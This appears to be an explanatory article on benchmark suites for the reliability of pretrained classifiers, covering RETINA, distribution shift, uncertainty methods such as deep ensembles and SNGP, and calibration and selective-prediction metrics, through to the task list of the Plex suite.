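# Benchmark suites for the reliability of pretrained models across many uncertainty tasks

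## What is a reliability suite, and why test a model on many uncertainty tasks?

A reliability suite is a collection of tests for a single machine-learning model. Each test measures a different property of the probabilities the model attaches to its answers: how closely they match the share of answers that are right, how well they separate good predictions from bad ones, and how they hold up when the data change or labelled examples are scarce. In this usage, a reliable model does well on all the tests without being adjusted for each one.

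In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) built a suite called RETINA, in which a model must classify whether a photograph of a retina shows diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, at a stage where the patient should see an eye specialist. They train a classifier on 35,126 scans that represent the United States, a country with widespread screening. Then they test it on 2,929 scans from India, which come from different patients and equipment and are visibly noisier. The classifier should still be accurate on these scans, and where it is not, its uncertainty should be high so that the scan goes to a doctor. To check this, Band and colleagues rank the scans by uncertainty, hand the most uncertain fraction to an imagined expert, and score the model on the rest. They repeat this for every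 possible fraction.

A second test uses disease more severe than any in the training set. Medical experts graded every scan from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form), and grade 2 or above counts as a case for referral. Band and colleagues removed all scans of grades 3 and 4 from the training set and tested on 3,524 of them. Many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease, so a good model could still give the right answer. Other signs, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, occur only in advanced cases. They hoped the model would diagnose these scans correctly but with higher uncertainty.

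The same data show why one score is not enough. About 19% of the American test scans call for referral. A program that ignored the photograph and gave every patient a 19% chance of disease would always answer "no referral" and be right about 81% of the time. Its calibration would be nearly perfect, because its stated confidence would also be 81%, but it would miss every sick patient. The referral test would reveal this flaw, because the program gives every scan the same uncertainty and could only choose patients to send to the doctor at random.

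### Predictions, pretraining and shift

All these tests start from the predictive distribution, the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers for one input. A retina scan has two possible answers, so the model gives two probabilities. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million photographs, gives a thousand, and researchers usually take the largest as the model's confidence. A neural network computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned against trusting these probabilities uncritically. Training determines the scores only where there are training data. For inputs far from those data, the network extrapolates, and the softmax can turn an extrapolated score into a probability close to 1.

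Pretraining means training a model first on a large general dataset, such as photographs or text from the web. Finetuning means training it further on a smaller dataset for a specific task, usually with a new final layer because the task has its own set of answers. A plain pretrained model is one that has gone through both steps without an ensemble or an added uncertainty method. Retina scans are hard for such a model because they look so little like web photographs.

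Any difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use is a distribution shift. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, illustrate the main kinds with a classifier trained on photographs of dogs:

- Covariate shift changes the inputs and leaves their relation to the labels alone. The classifier receives a drawing of a dog.
- Subpopulation shift draws the test data mainly from groups that were rare or absent in training. Every test image is a terrier.
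- Semantic shift brings in classes that were absent from training. The new image is a coyote.

Good behaviour depends on the kind of shift. The drawing and the terrier belong to known classes, so the model should classify them correctly. The coyote belongs to none of them, so the best outcome is a prediction with low confidence. The two kinds of shift can be hard to tell apart, as the retina case shows. Tran and colleagues classify the test on severe disease as semantic shift, which is right on the five-grade scale because grades 3 and 4 are new. But the model gives only two answers, and "refer" is correct for all of those scans, so they can also be seen as a subgroup of a known class that the training set left out.

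*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model may be accurate on some unfamiliar inputs and fail on rare inputs of a familiar type, so whether an input is familiar is a poor guide to whether the model will get it right. The paper argues that no model will cope with every situation and that a model's uncertainty should be high where it fails, so it evaluates accuracy under shift and quality of uncertainty together.

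### What the uncertainty methods do to a network

The same probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose four networks each give a scan a 50% chance of disease. The scan is probably blurred or borderline, and a fifth network would give a similar probability. If two networks instead give 95% and two give 5%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Such disagreement measures knowledge uncertainty, which together with the randomness in the data makes up total uncertainty. The methods below differ in which of the two they address and in how much computation they need.

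A deep ensemble is the most direct of them. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order, and the user averages their predicted probabilities. Older ensemble techniques trained each member on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks do better with more. Random starts are enough because training can end in many different solutions of similar quality, which do not all make the same mistakes. Five networks need five times as much storage as one, and five times as much compute to train and run.

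Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from one network. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step to prevent overfitting. Normally, all the units stay on after training. Gal and Ghahramani keep the random switching at prediction time, pass the same input through the network many times and average the outputs. The spread of the outputs indicates how uncertain the model is. They justify the method using Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, called the posterior, instead of one fixed set. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible, but they proved that training with dropout approximates it, with each random pattern of missing units acting as one draw from the distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this interpretation because practitioners often set the dropout rate without reference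 to the data, whereas any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. They found it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

*BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) keeps one weight matrix W for each layer, shared by all members of the ensemble, and gives member i two short vectors, r_i and s_i. The member's own weights are W multiplied, entry by entry, by the outer product of those vectors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the members share a million weights and each adds only 2,000 numbers. Scaling the inputs by r_i, applying W, and scaling the outputs by s_i gives the same result as building each member's matrix, so one pass can serve all members at once. In the image network that Wen and colleagues used, four members added 10% to the parameter count, where three further full copies would have added 300%. Sharing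 W limits how much the members can differ, since each is a simple rescaling of the same matrix.

The remaining two are last-layer methods, which replace the final layer of a single network. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that is narrow near the training examples and widens away from them. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) use one as the output layer, so that each class score comes with a variance, and a large variance pulls the probabilities towards an even split. They justify this with a worst-case argument that equal probabilities for all classes are the safest prediction if nothing is known about an input outside the training domain. But the layer can only measure distance in the network's internal representation, and ordinary training may map a strange input onto the same spot as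 a familiar one. Their full method, SNGP, therefore also constrains the hidden layers through spectral normalization, so that inputs which are far apart stay roughly far apart inside the network. It needs only one network and one pass. The method is still available in software. *probly* (2026), a paper on a library of uncertainty methods, describes a version for ImageNet that draws 100 samples from the Gaussian process, where Liu and colleagues use a closed formula by default.

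*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) describes the Gaussian process layer as capturing only part of the model uncertainty, because it covers the internal representation of an input but not the weights that produced that representation. An ensemble captures some of the remaining uncertainty because its members produce different representations.

A heteroscedastic last layer deals with a different problem, unreliable labels. "Heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise varies from input to input. For example, human labellers easily confuse two Swiss dog breeds, the Appenzeller and the Entlebucher. In *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) assume that each class has a score, that random noise shifts the scores, and that the class with the highest resulting score becomes the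 label. An ordinary softmax is the special case in which the noise is equally strong for every class and independent between classes. Their layer computes from the image how strong the noise is for each class and how it is correlated between classes, so a photograph of a dog may get a lot of noise on the two Swiss breeds and hardly any on elephants. The layer then draws many samples of the noise and averages the resulting probabilities. This represents randomness in the data but does not specifically address inputs unlike any in training, and Collier and colleagues combine the layer with a deep ensemble when they want to cover both.

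Because these methods work so differently, there is little reason to expect one of them to do best on every task. A Gaussian process layer should help with the coyote and a heteroscedastic layer with the two Swiss breeds, so a test of only one of these abilities would favor the method suited to it.

### From corrupted images to whole suites

Early tests had narrower aims. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven ways of getting probabilities from a network, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and several Bayesian methods. They distorted the test pictures for image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, and measured accuracy and calibration at every strength. They also used newsgroup posts, with half of the topics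 held out of training, and 37 million records of advertising clicks, in which they randomly replaced category values.

Ovadia and colleagues' main finding in 2019 was that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished network's confidence using held-out examples, worked well on undistorted images but got steadily worse as the corruption grew. On the shifted advertising data, it gave worse results than leaving the network unadjusted. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. The results were different on handwritten digits, the field's traditional toy problem. Accuracy barely separated the methods on rotated or displaced digits, although a score for the whole predictive distribution separated them clearly. The best method there under heavy shift was a Bayesian one,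 so anyone testing on digits alone would have picked a method that the researchers struggled to get working on ImageNet at all.

Later work has revised parts of this ranking. Last-layer methods did badly in 2019, sometimes worse than an unmodified network. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that SNGP beat other single-network methods on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), reports that SNGP matches a deep ensemble on both, with little more computation than one network needs. The networks have changed more than the methods. Ovadia and colleagues trained their image classifiers from scratch, whereas by 2022 Tran and colleagues could cite large pretrained models that had improved both accuracy and calibration under covariate shift.

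Meanwhile, each research group tended to work on its own benchmark. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), the forerunner of RETINA, warned that heavy reliance on UCI, a set of small tabular datasets, was leading researchers towards Bayesian methods unsuited to large problems. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) still found no broad, structured comparison of uncertainty methods on real applications, so people could not tell which method to choose for a given application.

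Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) observed in *Uncertainty Baselines* that earlier benchmarks each introduced one task and then went unmaintained, and that published comparisons often flattered new methods because nobody had tuned the simple alternatives properly. They released shared, tested code for 83 baselines covering 19 methods and 9 tasks, with at least five metrics per task and a record of how to tune each baseline. This made comparisons on any one task much fairer. It did not yet show which method was good overall, because coverage was uneven, with twelve methods for ImageNet, four for the retina task and three for a task on requests to a digital assistant. Users could also still choose a different method, with different settings, for every task.

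Tran and colleagues complained that work on reliability had split into narrow specialities. Much of it looked only at accuracy and calibration on ImageNet and its corrupted versions. Research on open-set recognition, the detection of inputs that belong to no training class, had produced methods that served only this purpose, often at the expense of other tasks, and nobody knew how far progress on one task carried over to the rest. They modelled their remedy on language processing, where benchmarks that combine many tasks had led researchers to develop general techniques. They built Plex, a family of pretrained models with added uncertainty methods, and assembled a suite of ten types of task to score each model's ordinary predictive distribution. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022), in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, call this testing "out-of-the-box", without customization for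 individual tasks.

Doing well on many uncertainty tasks is a strict requirement for one model, and it won't suit everyone. An engineer who only needs to detect unfamiliar inputs may be better off with a specialised detector. But the retina clinic uses the same model to diagnose patients, decide who sees a doctor, and handle diseases that weren't in the training set, so an improvement at one of these jobs doesn't help if it makes the model less accurate at another.

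It is less clear whether ensembles and Bayesian methods still add anything to a large pretrained model, and whether the answer depends on the task. Far fewer inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on billions of web images, and if its confidence is already reliable, these methods may have little left to correct. Ensembles also depend on members that make different mistakes, and members finetuned from the same pretrained network lack the independent random starts that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues relied on. The methods could still help, because finetuning sets are often small, retina scans are rare on the web, and wide pretraining does not enable a model to predict which of two Swiss dogs a human labeller will name.

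## How is each kind of uncertainty scored, and why can the scores disagree?

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated without helping to identify which of its answers are wrong. Its probabilities can also all be too high, even if every mistake gets a lower confidence than any correct answer. Whether an ensemble or a new last layer counts as an improvement therefore depends on the score.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets eight right. Model A has a confidence of 0.80 in every answer. Model B has a confidence of 0.99 in its eight right answers and 0.95 in its two wrong ones. The common measures, defined below, do not agree on which is better:

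| Measure | Better if | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (one bin) | low | 0 | 0.182 |
| Brier score on correctness | low | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| Negative log-likelihood of correctness | low | 0.500 | 0.607 |
| Calibration AUROC | high | 0.5 | 1 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) | low | 0.200 | 0.031 |
| Accuracy when a perfect expert takes the two least certain answers | high | 84% | 100% |
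| Area under the error-retention curve (R-AUC) | low | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Area under the F1-retention curve (F1-AUC) | high | 0.56 | 0.68 |

### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, usually bins of equal width. In each bin b they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions n_b out of N:

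ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

All of model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is 0. Model B's ECE depends on the number of bins. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that can decline to answer, uses 15 equal-width bins. All ten of B's answers fall in the top bin, which runs from 0.933 to 1. Their average confidence is 0.982 and their accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE is 0.182. With 25 bins, a boundary at 0.96 separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The right answers are underconfident by 0.01 and the wrong ones overconfident by 0.95, so the ECE rises to 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198.

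Wide bins lower the ECE because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside a bin. Very narrow bins raise it because each holds so few answers that its accuracy differs from the model's confidence by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 80% confidence and each answer has its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one. The ECE then averages 0.32 when it should be 0. Two ECE values are comparable only if they come from the same bins and from test sets of similar size.

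ECE is also misleading when one class is very common. The program that ignored the retina scan benefited from this, and a real classifier's errors can be hidden in the same way. In CivilComments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, only about 2.5% of comments are toxic. Suppose a classifier's confidence exactly matches its accuracy on 97% of all comments, but on the other 3%, the contentious ones, it is 90% confident and right half the time. That 40-point gap adds only 0.012 to the ECE, because ECE weights each gap by the number of comments affected, not by their importance.

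A forecaster can often lower their measured calibration error by reporting less than they know. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which forecasting 50% every time has an expected ECE that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, while reporting each case's true probability has an expected ECE of at least a third. This happens because ECE without bins groups only cases with identical forecasts. If the true probabilities all differ, each group has one case, and its outcome of 0 or 1 never matches the forecast. The paper finds that forecasting the base rate gives a lower error than reporting the true probabilities under all earlier calibration measures, including smoothed ones, and proposes a measure for yes-or-no outcomes that removes this incentive.

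*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a truthful measure for yes-or-no forecasts stops being truthful with more than two classes if researchers apply it to the model's confidence in its top answer, as they normally do with ECE. This happens because the forecast then also determines which answer gets graded. The paper gives a corrected version.

Sequential forecasts are even harder to score. Suppose 100 tosses of a fair coin produce 54 heads, followed by many events that are certain not to happen. A forecaster who said 50% for each toss is off by four points. If they also say 50% for eight of the impossible events, 54 of their 108 forecasts at 50% come true, and those forecasts look perfectly calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can fully remove such incentives in this setting while also giving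 a low error to correct forecasts and a high error to miscalibrated ones, though an approximate solution exists. Reliability suites grade a fixed set of predictions, so the two results from 2025 are more relevant to them. Even without deliberate gaming, researchers who choose the method with the lowest ECE may end up with the less informative model.

### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

Proper scoring rules avoid this incentive. The two common ones are the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score. Write p_ik for the probability that the model gives to class k on input i, and let y_ik be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

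NLL = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_i(true class)

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

Both can also score correctness alone, as in the table, by treating the model's confidence as the forecast probability that its answer is right. For a task with two classes, the full Brier score is twice the score on correctness, so results from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same version. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the model's confidence is p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

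The same algebra explains why A and B get such similar Brier scores. When answers are grouped by confidence, the score is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) within the groups. Model A has no gap, but its single group mixes right and wrong answers, so its score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. Each of Model B's groups contains only right or only wrong answers, so its 0.181 comes entirely from the gap. Judged by Brier score alone, the models look about equally good, even though they fail in opposite ways.

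Log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, for each of B's two wrong answers and 0.01 for each right answer. It would be infinite if the true answer had been given a probability of zero, so *ShiftGuard* raises all probabilities to at least 10⁻¹⁵. The penalty for one such mistake is then about 34.5, still enough to dominate the average of a small test set. The full Brier score for one prediction cannot exceed 2.

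Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, found that the Brier score did not correlate well with how a classifier and a human moderator performed together. A team that sends doubtful comments to a moderator needs the comments ranked correctly by uncertainty, which the Brier score measures only indirectly. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, make the same criticism and add that neither scoring rule works for confidence scores that don't come from the classifier's own probabilities.

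### Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

Kivlichan and colleagues proposed calibration AUROC for this purpose. They treat each mistake as the event to detect and the model's uncertainty as the detector. In terms of confidence c, the measure is

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

for a randomly drawn right answer and a randomly drawn wrong one. All of model A's answers tie, which gives 0.5, or chance. Model B gets 1 because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. The name is unfortunate, since the measure has nothing to do with calibration as ECE defines it. Model B would also score 1 with confidences of 0.02 and 0.01.

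An engineer can often repair calibration after training, but a poor ranking is harder to fix. Given enough held-out examples, one could learn to replace B's 0.99 with 1 and its 0.95 with 0, which would reduce the ECE to zero without changing the order. No such replacement can improve A's ranking, because all ten answers would still have the same confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) prove in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any correction that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the set of accepted answers unchanged at every acceptance rate.

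Two common corrections do not fit this rule exactly. Temperature scaling divides all class scores by one number before the softmax, which can slightly change how answers rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Rabanser and Papernot describe the effect on selective prediction as limited. Histogram binning gives every answer in a bin the same confidence, which creates ties and can make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it where a system has to choose which answers to withhold, however much it improves the ECE.

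Calibration AUROC also doesn't measure how many answers are right, so a model's score can rise when it makes more mistakes. If only the most and least confident of ten answers are wrong, accuracy is 80% and the AUROC is 0.5. If the second-least confident answer is also wrong, accuracy falls to 70% but the AUROC rises to 0.67, because two of the three mistakes are now at the bottom of the confidence ranking.

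### Withholding answers and asking an expert

Accuracy-rejection curves, like the one that the referral test on retina scans produces, do take accuracy into account. They show the accuracy on the answers that the model keeps, at every possible coverage, which is the share it keeps. Many papers plot the error rate instead, known as selective risk, and summarize it by the area under the risk-coverage curve. If R_k is the error rate among the k most confident answers, then

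AURC = (1/N) Σ_k R_k

Model A's answers all tie, so under *ShiftGuard*'s rule its score is the expected value under a random order. Its expected error rate is 0.2 at every coverage, which gives an AURC of 0.2. Model B's error rate is 0 through its first eight answers, 1/9 after nine and 2/10 after ten. The average of these ten rates is its AURC, 0.031.

Rabanser and Papernot compare such curves with the best that any ranking could achieve. A model with overall accuracy a can reach 100% accuracy up to coverage a, and at most a/c at any higher coverage c. Model B lies exactly on this ceiling, with 89% accuracy at 90% coverage, while model A stays at 80% accuracy at every coverage. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between a model's curve and the ceiling to five causes: unpredictable labels, a model too weak for the task, a wrong ranking, a small test set, and a remainder from imperfect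 training and distribution shift. Only one of these is the ranking, so a low curve does not prove that the confidences are poor.

The main weakness of AURC is how heavily it weights the most confident mistakes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites the area as a weighted sum of errors. The weight of an error in place j, counting from the most confident answer, is 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/N. In a test set of 10,000, a mistake in first place has a weight of about 9.8, while one in hundredth place, only one percent of the way down the ranking, has a weight of about 4.6. Traub and colleagues showed in 2024 that this weighting can reverse a comparison between methods. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, largely because of four very confident mistakes out of 446. The images behind the most confident mistakes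 were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The measure is still common. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* calls it popular, and the benchmark in *probly* reports the equivalent area for accuracy.

AURC values from different papers may not be comparable even when the method is the same. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range, which starts at one prediction rather than zero. By that definition, model B scores 0.023 instead of 0.031. The paper also warns against pooling predictions from several training runs. If each run has its own temperature correction, a confidence of 0.9 may mean different things in different runs, and the pooled area can differ noticeably from the average of the separate areas.

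The area under the whole curve may not matter to a clinic that operates at one coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy for withholding answers that is better than its rivals when it answers 50–70% of cases and worse at 80%. Its area is favourable, but it is the wrong choice for anyone who must answer 80% of cases. AURC also counts all mistakes equally. Two retina models would have the same AURC if their mistakes fell at the same places in the ranking, even if one sent sick patients home and the other referred healthy ones. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that such ties are possible whenever some errors are worse than others, and that AURC can even give the more harmful system the better score.

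Oracle collaborative accuracy, also from Kivlichan and colleagues, keeps the withheld cases in the count and assumes that a perfect expert answers them. If the expert can review a share α of all cases,

collaborative accuracy(α) = accuracy + α · review efficiency(α)

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed answers that the model got wrong. Let the expert take two of the ten answers. Model A can only pick them at random, so on average a fifth of the reviewed answers are wrong and the total is 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84%. Model B sends exactly its two mistakes and reaches 100%.

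The formula ignores the mistakes that real experts make. Kivlichan and colleagues point out that it is also less informative when one class is rare. A program that calls every comment harmless is already 97.5% accurate on CivilComments before any review, so sending the right comments to an expert can raise its score only slightly. They prefer to compute the classifier's ordinary AUROC or area under the precision-recall curve after the expert's corrections.

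The choice between A and B depends on how the confidences will be used. Model A suits a planner who needs the confidence values themselves, because they correctly predict 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers, while B's predict only 18. Model B suits a clinic with a fixed amount of expert time, because reviewing the least certain fifth of its answers catches every mistake. But the clinic has to set its cut-off by rank or learn it from its own data. If it referred every answer with a confidence below 90%, the expert would get all of A's answers and none of B's.

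### Retention curves

Malinin and colleagues needed a measure that would also work for temperatures, translations and the paths of cars, where an answer can be slightly or badly wrong. To draw their error-retention curve, they start with all of the model's predictions and replace them one at a time with the true answers, beginning with the most uncertain. They plot the average error over the whole dataset against the retention fraction r, which is the share of predictions that are still the model's own. Replaced predictions count as zero error. R-AUC is the area under this curve. When answers are simply right or wrong, the height of the curve is one minus the collaborative accuracy.

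Dividing by the whole dataset, and not only by the answers the model keeps, also removes the extreme weights of AURC. Traub and colleagues recommend the same area for selective prediction, under the name AUGRC. In their benchmark, switching to it from AURC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. For right-or-wrong answers they derive a formula that depends only on the accuracy a and the calibration AUROC:

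R-AUC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

Model A scores 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. Model B's ranking is perfect, so only the second term is left and it scores 0.02. A third model that is right 96% of the time but has random confidences also scores 0.02. The score alone therefore does not distinguish a moderately accurate model that finds all its mistakes from a very accurate model that finds none of them.

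Malinin and colleagues combine accuracy and ranking on purpose, and the clinic wants fewer mistakes in total. To show how much the ranking contributes, they plot two more curves for each model, one with a random order and one with the best possible order. At 80% accuracy, the random order gives an area of 0.10 and the best order gives 0.02, so A matches the random order and B matches the best. The third model also matches its random order, but its range is much lower, from 0.02 down to 0.0008.

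They were not fully satisfied with R-AUC. If most errors are of similar size, the area depends more on accuracy than on the order of the predictions. In tasks such as predicting temperature, random noise in the measurements dominates the curve once the large errors are gone. They therefore added the F1-retention curve, which first turns every error into a yes-or-no judgement. A prediction is acceptable if its error is below a fixed threshold, for example one degree for temperature. At each retention fraction they compute

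- precision, the share of retained predictions that are acceptable,
- recall, the share of all acceptable predictions that the model retains,
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

F1-AUC is the area under this curve, and F1@95% is its height when the model keeps 95% of its predictions, the practical limit used for all tasks. When A and B keep all their predictions, both have an F1 of 0.89. When each keeps 80%, B has an F1 of 1 and A about 0.80.

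Traub and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that F1-AUC falls as accuracy rises above about 56%. Under the formula, a model with a perfect ranking scores 0.68 on a large test set with B's proportions, as in the table, but a model that gets everything right scores only 0.61. The second model has only acceptable predictions to discard, so its recall falls from the start. F1@95% is affected much less because it discards only a twentieth of the predictions. Anyone using F1-AUC to compare two models of different accuracy should also look at their accuracies.

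### Detecting unfamiliar classes

For open-set recognition, researchers mix test images from known classes with images from classes that were not in the training set. They score each image for unfamiliarity and compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a random image from a new class scores higher than a random image from a known class, with ties counting half. The AUROC depends on how they calculate the unfamiliarity score.

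Tran and colleagues use the maximum softmax probability in most of their tests, so the score is simply

u(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

The maximum class probability comes from the model's ordinary output, so it can be used to test models without customization. But it can be low either because an image is unfamiliar or because it fits several known classes. Given a photograph of a Swiss mountain dog, a model may split its probability between two breeds in the training set, and the maximum may then be as low as for a coyote, which was not in the training set. A very strange image can also get a high maximum because the model extrapolates.

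Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal representation h(x) instead, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. Researchers compute the mean μ_k of these numbers for each training class, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how they vary around the means. The unfamiliarity of an image is its distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min_k (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

The inverse covariance makes a given difference count for more in directions where training images vary little. The method needs no trained output layer, and Tran and colleagues use it to test a pretrained model they have not finetuned. It assumes that each class forms a cloud of roughly the same elliptical shape, which may not be true of real representations.

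Relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant from 2021, subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training images together, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0:

RM(x) = M(x) − (h(x) − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_0)

Subtracting the distance from the overall cloud reduces the effect of unusual features that have nothing to do with class. Suppose a dog in strange lighting is at distance 10 from its own class and 9 from the overall cloud, while a coyote is at distance 8 from the nearest dog class and 3 from the overall cloud. Plain distance ranks the dog as more unusual, but the relative scores are 1 for the dog and 5 for the coyote, so the ranking reverses. The subtraction may also lower the score of an image that is far from everything, so this variant is better at detecting classes that resemble the known ones than at detecting completely foreign images.

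With any of these scores, the AUROC depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. *probly* therefore reports results for classes close to ImageNet's separately from results for distant ones, such as pictures of textures. It also ranks images by knowledge uncertainty in this test but by total uncertainty in selective prediction, so a method's results on the two tasks come from different scores. AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones, only about 8% of the inputs it flags will be unfamiliar.

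AUROC also does not measure whether the probabilities are calibrated once unfamiliar classes appear. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and tested them on all ten, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.069 to 0.011 when the test contained only known classes, but only from 0.346 to 0.230 in the open-set test. To compute the Brier score, they needed a probability of "unknown", which they defined as the product of (1 − p_k) over the known classes. This product is largest when the network gives every known class the same probability, and with six classes that maximum is only 0.33, so the formula can never rate an input as more likely unknown than known. Three years later, Rabanser and Papernot still listed the rejection of unfamiliar inputs as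 future work for their own analysis of selective prediction.

### Disagreement among human labellers

All the measures so far assume one correct answer per input. For label uncertainty, researchers collect several human ratings for each image and compare the model's probabilities p_k with the share q_k of raters who chose each class. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_k q_k · log(q_k / p_k)

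The KL divergence between the raters' votes and the model's probabilities is zero when the two distributions match. If six of ten raters call a dog an Appenzeller and four an Entlebucher, a model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0. A model that splits its probability evenly scores 0.02, and one that gives 0.99 to the Appenzeller scores 1.18. Up to a constant that does not depend on the model, the divergence is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the individual votes. It is therefore also infinite when the model gives zero probability to a class that even one rater chose.

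The human distribution is an estimate. Even if the whole population of raters would split evenly, ten raters will quite often split six to four, and a model that correctly predicts an even split then gets a small penalty. *probly* treats the votes as a reasonable proxy for the true distribution and does not account for the raters' own uncertainty, such as whether they know the breeds at all.

KL divergence and ECE can also favor different models on the same images. Most datasets keep only one label per image, often the majority vote. If raters split six to four on each of a thousand dog images, always with the majority for "Appenzeller", then "Appenzeller" counts as correct every time. A model that gives it a confidence of 0.6 matches the raters but has an ECE of 0.4 and looks badly underconfident. A model with a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.01, but its KL divergence from the raters'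 votes is worse because it gives almost no weight to the answer that four in ten of them chose.

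## What does the Plex suite contain, and how does it reach one overall score?

Tran and colleagues sort their ten types of task into three groups. Four concern uncertainty: calibration, selective prediction, open-set recognition and label uncertainty. Three concern the predictions themselves, on ordinary test data, under covariate shift and under subpopulation shift. The other three, which they call adaptation, concern learning from few examples. In few-shot learning, the model gets 1, 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. Few-shot uncertainty measures calibration and open-set recognition under the same conditions. In active learning, the model's probabilities determine which images people label next.

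The tasks draw on 40 datasets, 14 for finetuning and 26 for testing under shift. The abstract of the Tran and colleagues workshop version gives 36, so the count can differ between accounts of the same suite. The main combinations are:

| Task | Training data | Covariate shift | Subpopulation shift | New classes | Rater disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures, 10 classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | SP-CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-10H |
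| Small pictures, 100 classes | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | SP-CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | none |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | ImageNet | 7 datasets | none | Places365 | ImageNet ReaL-H |
| Retina scans | RETINA | scans from India | none | severe disease | none |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | MNLI | MNLI-mismatched | HANS | none | none |
| Toxic comments | WikipediaTalk | CivilComments | CivilCommentsIdentity | none | none |
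| Requests to a digital assistant | NaLUE | none | NaLUE-tail | two sets of out-of-scope requests | none |

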